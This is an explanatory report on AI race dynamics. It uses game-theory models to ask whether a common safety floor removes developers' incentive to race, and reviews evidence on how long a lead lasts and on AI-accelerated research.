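# Do equal safety costs remove AI developers' incentive to race?

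## What is the argument that equal safety costs would end the race?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to stay ahead. Economists call such competition a technology race when the largest reward goes to the company that arrives first. Many people who work on AI safety think that racing makes developers careless. Testing a system and guarding it against misuse take money, staff and time, so a careful developer may fall behind a less careful one. Requiring every developer by law to do the same safety work seems to solve this problem, because developers would no longer fall behind by being careful and so would have no reason to skimp. This claim is called the equalization argument, and the legally binding minimum it recommends is called a safety floor.

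### What developers compete for, and what care costs them

The prize in a race is whatever the winner gains over the losers, and in AI it could be very large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its commitments to computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spending on that scale makes sense only if customers keep choosing the company's models. Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier systems, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

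The first-mover advantage is the part of the prize that a company gets simply by being earlier than its rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list its usual sources in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper they wrote at OpenAI. An early company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, tie customers to its product, and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before others do. They concede that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research for free. They analyze only cases where the first-mover advantage is at least moderate.

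A developer weighs the prize against the safety cost. A careful developer pays for data work, testing and research into how its system might fail. It may have to hold back a finished product until the tests are done. It may also have to sell a worse product (Askell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a lower top speed) or give up a profitable line of business. The trade-off is clearest with computing power. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the same chips can serve customers, run capability research, which makes models stronger, or run safety research, but can do only one of these at a time.

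Safeguards also burden customers, who can switch to another developer. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. Anthropic was meanwhile advertising new models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A better filter can reduce interruptions without reducing safety, but the episode shows developers competing over how much their safeguards disrupt customers' work.

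An accident would hurt the business of a developer that skimps on safety, but the developer would bear only part of the loss. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Most of a loss like that would fall on people outside the company, including its competitors.

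Askell and colleagues, following earlier work on AI races, describe the result as a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut as well to recover their places. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worthwhile. By then, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been had they all been careful, but their systems are more dangerous.

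Anthropic gave this kind of pressure as a reason for changing its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to include a pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold of ability unless the company could be certain of its safety. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, dropped the pledge. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it added that this had not yet happened. The pressure has not removed every safeguard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company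 will maintain some whatever its rivals do, such as those against help with chemical and biological weapons. Although a company that is loosening a promise has an obvious interest in pointing to its competitors, Anthropic's reasoning is what one would expect in a race to the bottom.

### The case for a common floor

If taking care puts a company behind its competitors, a rule that applies to all of them looks like the solution. Askell and colleagues write that government regulation either "removes the option to underinvest in safety" or makes underinvestment more expensive through fines. They ask why other industries have not raced to the bottom. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the "bottom"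 to a level the public accepts. They did not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that some other factor may be involved.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, has used the same logic to explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. He said in a June article (UChicago Harris, 2026) that they may do so because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety" to keep up with rivals. He was commenting on *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety.

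The equalization argument is strong because it relies on little goodwill. A developer that cares only about profit can, without hypocrisy, refuse to be careful alone and still want a law that forces both it and its rivals to be careful. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

### Two developers and a choice about care

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each earn 10, and that taking care costs 3. A developer that skimps on safety gets to market sooner and takes 4 from a careful rival. Each developer that skimps also adds 2.5 of expected harm (the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability) for A and for B.

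If both take care, each keeps 10 − 3 = 7. If only A skimps, A ends with 10 + 4 − 2.5 = 11.5 and B ends with 10 − 3 − 4 − 2.5 = 0.5. If both skimp, neither takes anything from the other, but each suffers the harm twice and ends with 10 − 5 = 5. The table lists A's result first.

| | B takes care | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 7, 7 | 0.5, 11.5 |
| **A skimps** | 11.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 |

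In the table, if B takes care, A does better by skimping, with 11.5 instead of 7. If B skimps, A still does better by skimping, with 5 instead of 0.5. The same holds for B, so both skimp. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, calls this an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Here both developers get 5, when both could have had 7 by taking care.

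A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. The dilemma is the standard example of a more general problem. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, describes how agents who each act rationally in their own interest can produce an outcome that none of them wants.

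Askell and colleagues give a test for whether trusting B would lead A to take care. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will take care. Care is rational for A only if 7*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) is larger than 11.5*p* + 5(1 − *p*). With these numbers, the second expression is larger by 4.5 for every value of *p*, so A would skimp even if it were certain that B would take care.

A safety floor works differently because it removes the option to skimp, so its effect does not depend on anyone's expectations. Only the top left cell of the table remains, and each developer gets 7. Without the floor, each would have got 5, so both would vote for it, even a developer that had been skimping.

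This result depends on the floor holding for everyone. Askell and colleagues note that it might not, because AI companies can move to another country fairly easily and regulators may be unable to tell how risky a system is. These problems of reach and enforcement are serious for any actual law, but they would weaken almost any rule. The more interesting question is whether the equalization argument works even if the floor binds every competitor and all of them comply in full, and the rest of this report addresses that case.

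### The same choice about speed

The table includes only the developers' decision about care, but in practice they also decide how fast to go. A developer that meets every safety requirement can still move computing power from customers to capability research, hire more researchers, or release its next model sooner. Askell and colleagues write that companies that agree not to compete over safety may go on competing over research and development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, leaves the same freedom. It is voluntary, so it is not strictly a floor, but according to Gan it provides for safety audits and sets no limit on speed.

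Suppose the floor is in force and both developers have paid their safety cost of 3. Each now chooses to go slow or fast, with the same stakes as before. A fast developer takes 4 from a slow rival, and each fast developer adds 2.5 of expected harm to both.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 7, 7 | 0.5, 8.5 |
| **A goes fast** | 8.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

The game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If B goes slow, A gets 8.5 by going fast instead of 7, and if B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast instead of 0.5. Both therefore go fast, and each gets 2.

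That is less than the 5 they got by skimping without a floor, but only because the first table gave the developers no way to race on speed. If they can both skimp and go fast, and the harms add together, then without a floor they will do both, and each ends with 10 − 10 = 0. The floor raises that to 2, so it is worth having, but it recovers only 2 of the 7 that full restraint would have brought.

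A defender of the equalization argument can object that the harm in the second table might not occur if both developers met a good enough minimum safety standard. They would still race, but the race would harm no one, and each would keep 7. This objection fails if capabilities can outrun the safety measures that the standard requires. Mills reported that Anthropic acknowledged this possibility in its prospectus, which said that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test the corresponding safeguards.

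The size of the prize also matters. Suppose a fast developer takes only 2 from a slow rival instead of 4. Without a floor, a developer still gains by skimping, because it saves 3 and wins 2 but loses only 2.5 to harm. With a floor, a developer that goes fast wins 2 but loses 2.5, so both stay slow and keep their 7. The equalization argument is correct in this case. Whether it is correct for AI depends on the actual sizes of these gains and losses, which invented numbers can't establish.

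### Three incentives inside one decision

The word "race" covers several reasons for haste. In the first table, a developer that skimps on safety saves 3 in safety costs and gains 4 in the contest with its rival, but brings 2.5 of harm on itself, for a net gain of 4.5.

A safety floor removes the incentive to save the safety cost by racing. Once the cost of 3 is compulsory, a developer pays it whether it goes slow or fast, so it no longer affects which option is better.

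Winning the prize is worth 4 in both tables. Winning depends on which developer is ahead, and a safety cost that falls equally on both does not change what the leader can take from the other.

Under a floor, speed becomes the main way left to compete for the prize. Speed is also valuable in itself, which the tables leave out. A system that is ready a year early starts earning a year early, and money now is worth more than the same amount later. Gan counts this gain separately from the contest for the prize, and a developer with no rivals would still have it.

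## Why does the reward for coming first outlast a shared cost?

If a developer bears the same safety cost at any speed, that cost doesn't weaken its incentive to hurry for the reward of coming first. How far this holds depends on the kind of cost the minimum safety standard imposes and on how reliably the faster developer wins.

### A race as a lottery

The simplest model of such a race comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying for political favors in 1980. Each competitor puts in effort it can't recover, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, just as someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle has a 30% chance. Economists call this a lottery contest or Tullock contest, and *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes it as a widely adopted model. In a race between AI developers, effort means whatever makes a developer faster, such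 as computing power for capability research, so effort and speed are the same quantity.

Suppose that two equally able developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100, and that each unit of speed costs 1. If A goes at speed *x* and B at speed *y*, A's expected payoff is

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

A gains by going faster as long as the extra chance of winning is worth more than the extra cost. One more unit of speed raises A's chance by about *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so A stops adding speed when

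100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

B faces the same condition, so in equilibrium the two speeds are equal. Setting *y* = *x* gives 100/(4*x*) = 1, so *x* = 25. Each developer spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, and keeps 25 on average. If both went at half that speed, each would still have an even chance and would keep 37.5 on average. But they wouldn't stay at that speed, because either could gain by speeding up alone.

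If a safety floor costs each developer 10 regardless of speed, A's payoff falls by 10 at every speed, so its best speed stays the same. Both developers still go at 25, and each keeps 15 instead of 25.

A floor could instead require safety work costing 1 for every unit of speed. Each unit of speed then costs 2, the condition becomes 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 2, and both developers go at 12.5. The table shows why they slow down, giving A's expected payoff at four speeds while B is still going at 25.

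| A's speed | No safety cost | Fixed cost of 10 | Safety cost of 1 per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 24.5 | 14.5 | −5.5 |

The fixed cost lowers every payoff by the same amount, so A's best choice is still 25. When the cost rises with speed, A does better by slowing down. B has the same reason to slow down, and they settle at 12.5.

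An annual audit or a security team of a set size is a fixed cost. A rule that developers must spend a dollar on safety research for every dollar they spend on capability research imposes a speed-linked cost. Some costs, such as testing each new model, are harder to classify. The cost per model is the same, but a developer that speeds up by releasing more models pays for more tests.

The speed-linked cost has a surprising advantage for the developers. Each now spends 12.5 on speed and 12.5 on safety, which is 25 in total, as it was without a floor, and each still keeps 25. The money for safety comes out of what they would have spent trying to outrun each other. A fixed cost comes out of their profits. In this model, then, a developer that cares only about profit should prefer the floor that slows it down. (The model leaves out the value of having a system earlier, which a slower race would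 delay.)

A large enough fixed cost does change the race by driving developers out. With two developers, this happens when the cost is above 25. At 30, for example, each loses 5 if both stay, so one does better to leave, and the other then has no rival to outrun. With more developers, some can leave while the rest keep racing. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for any number of contestants. In that equilibrium, three equal developers each race at a speed of 22.2 and have 11.1 left before the fixed cost. A fixed cost of 12 would therefore push one of them out. The combined speed would fall from 66.7 to 50, but the two remaining developers would each speed up to 25.

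A fixed safety cost also slows developers that cannot raise more money. Suppose each has only 30 to spend. Without the safety cost, it spends 25 on speed and has 5 left over. With a safety cost of 10, it has only 20 left for speed. A shortage of chips could have the same effect. The argument that fixed costs do not slow developers therefore applies better to those that can raise more money and buy more chips than to those that cannot.

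### When the floor makes rivals more equal

The two developers have been alike so far, but the equalization argument is mostly about developers that differ. Suppose A skimps on safety and pays 1 for each unit of speed, while B takes care and pays 2. A floor makes A take the same care, which raises its cost to 2. B's caution then no longer puts it behind, as the floor's supporters intend. But the developers might also race harder when the race is closer.

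In the lottery contest, the floor lowers total effort. The total equals the prize divided by the sum of the two unit costs, which is one of the standard examples in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020). Before the floor, the total is 100/3, or 33.3, of which A provides 22.2 and B 11.1. With the floor, it falls to 100/4, or 25, because A slows down to 12.5 while B speeds up only slightly, also to 12.5.

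The result reverses if the faster developer is certain to win. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize but the losers pay their bids too. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out its equilibria and listed research and development races among its uses. In equilibrium, each developer chooses its speed at random. If B knew how fast A would go, B would either go slightly faster or give up, and A would then want to change its speed.

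When each unit of speed costs A 1 and B 2, B never goes faster than 50, because at that speed its costs would equal the whole prize. A therefore never needs to exceed 50 either. In equilibrium, A picks any speed between 0 and 50 with equal likelihood, averaging 25. B picks zero half the time and otherwise picks from the same range with equal likelihood, averaging 12.5. Their average speeds total 37.5.

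These odds leave neither developer with a better choice. If B goes at speed *x*, it beats A with probability *x*/50. That chance is worth 2*x*, which is what the speed costs, so B breaks even whether it races or gives up. A comes out 50 ahead at any speed in the range because B gives up so often.

Once the floor raises A's cost to 2, the developers are equal and B stops giving up. Each now picks an effort level at random, with all levels between 0 and 50 equally likely, and their combined effort rises to 50 on average.

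| Contest and unit costs | A's average speed | B's average speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 1 and 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Lottery, 2 and 2 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| All-pay auction, 1 and 2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| All-pay auction, 2 and 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

In the auction, the whole increase comes from the careful developer. A's average speed stays the same, even though the cost of its speed has doubled, because its rival might still go as fast as 50. The reversal remains if the danger depends on the faster developer's speed rather than the total. The average speed of the faster developer falls from 22.2 to 12.5 in the lottery contest but rises from 29.2 to 33.3 in the auction.

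The floor slows the race by making speed more expensive, but it also makes the rivals more equal, which in the auction speeds the race up. A high enough floor still reduces total effort. If it raised both unit costs to 3, total effort in the auction would be 33.3, compared with 37.5 without a floor.

The effect of equality can be strong. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) found that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the favor most. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) explains that the others may compete harder without a dominant bidder. Suppose a third developer, C, joins the example with a unit cost of 2. If A's unit cost stays at 1, total effort is at most 37.5. If A is banned from the race, B and C together provide 50.

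Gale and Stegeman show that this exclusion result depends on the prize always going to the highest bidder. Bertoletti (2006), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, found that it also fails under some common assumptions about an organizer who does not know how much each bidder values the prize.

Che and Gale argue in *Caps on Political Lobbying* that even an equal limit on effort can increase total effort. In the earlier example, where A and B have unit costs of 1 and 2, a speed limit of 22 would prevent A from outrunning B, so B would stop giving up. Both would go at 22, raising total effort from 37.5 to 44. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could similarly shorten the wait for an innovation. But the faster developer would go at 22 instead of an average of 29.2, so the limit would speed up progress only if progress depended on the developers' combined effort. A limit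 below 18.75 would reduce total effort as well.

### Does a level field usually mean a harder race?

Much of the research on contests assumes that the purpose of leveling the playing field is to increase effort. Golf gives strong players a handicap and horse racing makes favorites carry extra weight, to keep the competition exciting. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, survey such policies and generally assume that the organizer wants as much effort as possible. They note that more effort is not always good for society, for example when it wastes resources or does harm. A policy that increases effort could therefore be the wrong one for a regulator worried about speed.

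The usual explanation is that a weak competitor gives up, which lets a strong one relax. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that this "discouragement effect" has no robust basis in theory, at least for contests in which everyone chooses effort once. In one of their examples, two competitors' total effort rises as they become less equal. Total effort also depends on how an organizer levels the contest. In the lottery contest with unit costs of 1 and 2, raising the lower cost to 2 cuts total effort from 33.3 to 25, lowering the higher cost to 1 increases total effort to 50, and moving both costs to 1.5 leaves total effort at 33.3.

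Evidence from sport is also mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence made other competitors do worse in golf and chess, but better in sprinting and swimming. We can't tell from this research whether a safety floor would make AI developers race harder, but it does show that equality alone is a poor guide to how hard competitors will try.

The degree to which greater speed improves a developer's chance of winning matters more. The lottery contest and the all-pay auction are two ends of a range, as Baye and colleagues point out. Across this range, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total after each developer's speed is raised to some power. With a power of 1, a developer that is twice as fast as its rival is twice as likely to win. With a power of 2, it is four times as likely. As the power grows without limit, the faster developer's chance of winning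 approaches certainty.

For two equal developers with a unit cost of 1, increasing the power from 1 to 2 raises each one's speed from 25 to 50. Their combined spending then equals the whole prize, so if they also had to pay a fixed safety cost, at least one of them would expect a loss from staying in the race. These formulas cannot show how decisive an early lead is in AI, which is an empirical question.

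### When losing the race does not protect anyone

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the economic literature on technology races to models published by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. In these models, firms choose how much to invest in research, which affects how fast they innovate. Later work added preemption, in which a firm moves earlier than it would like because a rival might otherwise move first. Gan's model of AI is also a contest over arrival dates.

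In the standard models, a firm that fails loses its investment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks what happens if failure ruins everyone. The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Two competitors are close to launching such a system. One becomes the leader by launching first, and the other becomes the follower. Their expected payoffs are

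Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Here *V* is the value of a safe system, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, and *S* is the follower's share of the value. *D* is the loss that each competitor suffers if the system is unsafe, and *I* is the leader's cost of launching. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a competitor subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead.

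Suppose, for illustration, that launching costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, ruin costs each competitor 400, and the follower gets no share of a safe system's value. The expected loss from ruin is then 80 for both. If a safe system is worth 100, the leader expects 80 − 80 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −80, so leading is still better than following even though both expect a loss.

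With these numbers, leading beats following whenever the system is worth more than 12.5, but leading is profitable only above 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because competitors there launch even though they expect to lose. Making ruin worse does not deter them. If ruin costs 800 instead of 400, the leader expects −90 and the follower −160, so leading is still better by 70. The region then widens to run from 12.5 to 212.5.

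A larger share for the follower can eliminate the region. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives a simple form of Tan's condition, in which the region exists only if *D* is greater than *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). In the example, if the follower gets 30% of the value, the loss from ruin has to exceed 37.5 for the region to exist. If the follower gets nothing, any expected loss from ruin is enough.

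Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI model, waiting doesn't protect a competitor, because the other one launches anyway.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If neither competitor launched, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −10. Tan leaves this possibility out because the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's launch is the default. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can see each other stop. When the danger is high enough relative to the profit from continuing, a firm in their model wants to stop if and only if its rival does. The firm then takes the ruin into account, because stopping can prevent it.

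Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but Tan compares the two payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best launch date to later work. This omits what a competitor might gain by waiting until its system is safer. Tan also assumes two identical competitors that learn about safety at the same rate and would suffer equally from ruin, although the cancellation should still hold with more than two competitors.

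A safety floor would help somewhat even in this model. If it raised the probability of a safe system from 0.8 to 0.95, the suicide region would shrink from 12.5–112.5 to about 10.5–31.6. The lower end would fall slightly because a safer system is worth more to the winner. If the floor also made launching more expensive, the lower end would rise, since only the leader pays to launch. Safety costs that both competitors have already paid would not affect the decision.

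The floor could also remove a motive that Tan calls the "saviour premium". A developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to come first, which is to prevent the rival's launch. Suppose it puts its system's chance of being safe at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7. If ruin means a loss of 400, launching first is worth an extra 40 to it, more than the whole cost of launching. If a common standard made both systems equally safe, and both developers believed it, this motive would disappear, but the ordinary reason to come first would remain.

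Tan's remedies directly change the payoffs of leading and following. One would require the leader to deposit money before launching and lose it if the system proved unsafe. The rule would apply to both competitors, but only the one that launched would risk the deposit, so the cost would not cancel out. Tan calculates that, in a winner-takes-all race, a deposit of twice *D* would make the leader wait until launching was worthwhile for both competitors together. In the example, the deposit would be 800, and the system would have to be worth 212.5 before the leader launched.

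Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, so the proposal is more practical for disasters that society would survive. In Tan's formula, the leader pays when the system is unsafe, but under the proposed rule, a developer loses its deposit when it launches without an independent safety certificate. A developer that got its certificate might therefore have little fear of losing the deposit, and it could still race to launch first.

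The other remedy Tan suggests is a windfall clause, an agreement to share the gains from AGI after someone has won. In the example, the follower would need about 47% of the system's value for the leader to wait until 212.5. Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies require an authority that can coerce the competitors, and that no such authority exists worldwide. A safety floor that binds every developer would also require one, but complying with it would be a much smaller sacrifice for the winner than giving up nearly half the system's value.

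## How large is the advantage of arriving first in AI?

A safety floor leaves the reward for coming first in place, so its effect on the race depends on the size of that reward. The winner could gain a commercial lead, with more customers and better margins than its rivals. It could use its AI to speed up its research into better AI, so that its lead keeps growing. Or it could gain strategic power, for itself or its country, over everyone without an equally capable system. The commercial reward is the easiest to study, and the evidence suggests that commercial leads are valuable but don't last long.

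### How long does a lead last?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a leader's abilities stay exclusive. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at around three months in October 2025 and at six to seven months in cybersecurity a year later.

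The result depends heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models for a public test, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth. On the 35 benchmarks that the Chinese developer Moonshot published for its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

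It is also unclear whether followers are catching up faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used another index and found that the lag fell from a peak of 9.8 months to 3.4. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the time followers need to catch up halves with each new era of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But matching OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the same era as Opus 4.5, took six months, so the halving depends partly on which model is chosen.

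These measurements count from a model's release, although its developer can use it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a 114-day delay for Anthropic's Mythos, counting up to the release of Fable. With a delay of that length, a follower that matches a public model after four months could be almost eight months behind what the leader had in house, minus any time the follower held back its own model.

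Between the leading developers, the gaps are much shorter. In Epoch AI's scores, the top place changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026:

| Release date | New top model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
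| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

The uncertainty ranges around these scores overlap, so some of the changes may be noise, but neither company had a clear lead. The leading companies have also changed over a longer period. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Google trading first place in 2024 and 2025, followed by a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why is it hard to keep an ability exclusive?

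AI developers copy their rivals' methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that methods spread because researchers gossip and change jobs, and because other developers can reconstruct a method from public information once they know it works. After OpenAI released o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training.

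A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this makes a follower's computing power several times as effective. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google alleges that somebody prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it works.

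Copying has limits, however. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold difference. A leader can also withhold its best model or sell it only to selected customers, leaving followers little to distill.

### What is a commercial lead worth?

A short lead can be lucrative if the leader keeps renewing it. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks, so open models remain in "perpetual catch-up". At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue over four months is about $22 billion. A four-month lead is worth less than that, because Anthropic would keep many of its customers even if a rival caught up.

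Anthropic's rise shows that a lead in AI can be lucrative but gives little protection against later entrants. OpenAI started the generative AI boom with ChatGPT, and Anthropic did not compete for the top of the leaderboards while OpenAI and Google competed over reasoning. But Anthropic was the first to get a coding agent right, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and it has added more than $65 billion in annualized revenue since the general release of Claude Code in May 2025.

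Customers seem willing to switch. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing twice as much text per day as OpenAI's programming interface had in late March. But customers don't always choose the model with the highest test scores. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that several engineers at Google DeepMind threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude for Google's tools. A better rival could win them over if they preferred Claude for its quality, but if they preferred it out of habit, Anthropic's lead would outlast its technical advantage.

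*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes fierce competition among the leading developers but warns that economies of scale could concentrate the market later. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so a developer with more users can afford to spend more on training.

Being large and arriving first are different advantages, though. Second Thoughts points out that Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding. The market could shrink to three companies without the earliest of them winning it. Arriving early helps a company become large mainly because early revenue helps pay for chips.

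### Could a lead feed on itself?

The commercial record may be a poor guide if AI takes over AI research. The developer with the best AI would then have the best researchers too, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. Epoch AI warns that this could widen the gap between leaders and followers even if their shares of computing power stayed the same. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at leading companies by January 2026.

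The most direct evidence comes from METR, an AI evaluation organization whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

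Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

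Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. A follower without a comparable model would therefore struggle to keep up, however much it spent on staff.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

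Rapid progress alone does not show that a lead compounds. Suppose a follower is four months behind when AI raises the leader's pace to 1.7 times normal. If the follower gets the same speed-up four months later, it still reaches each level of ability four months after the leader. The gap in ability grows from 4 to 6.8 months of normal progress, then stays there unless the pace rises again. If the follower never gets the speed-up, the gap reaches 12.4 months of normal progress after a year and keeps growing.

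The advantage of arriving first therefore depends on whether some developers speed up much more than others. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, puts progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic but only 1.4 times across all developers' models. Anthropic may be pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores might reflect a lagging company catching up or an unusually large increase in training.

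Google's experience is harder to interpret. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some of the work was becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since AI can do much of the work on a new model without raising the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound confident.

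If Google's report and METR's assessment were both accurate, two leading developers were getting very different benefits from AI in the same month. That would be a serious sign of a compounding lead, but the two used different methods.

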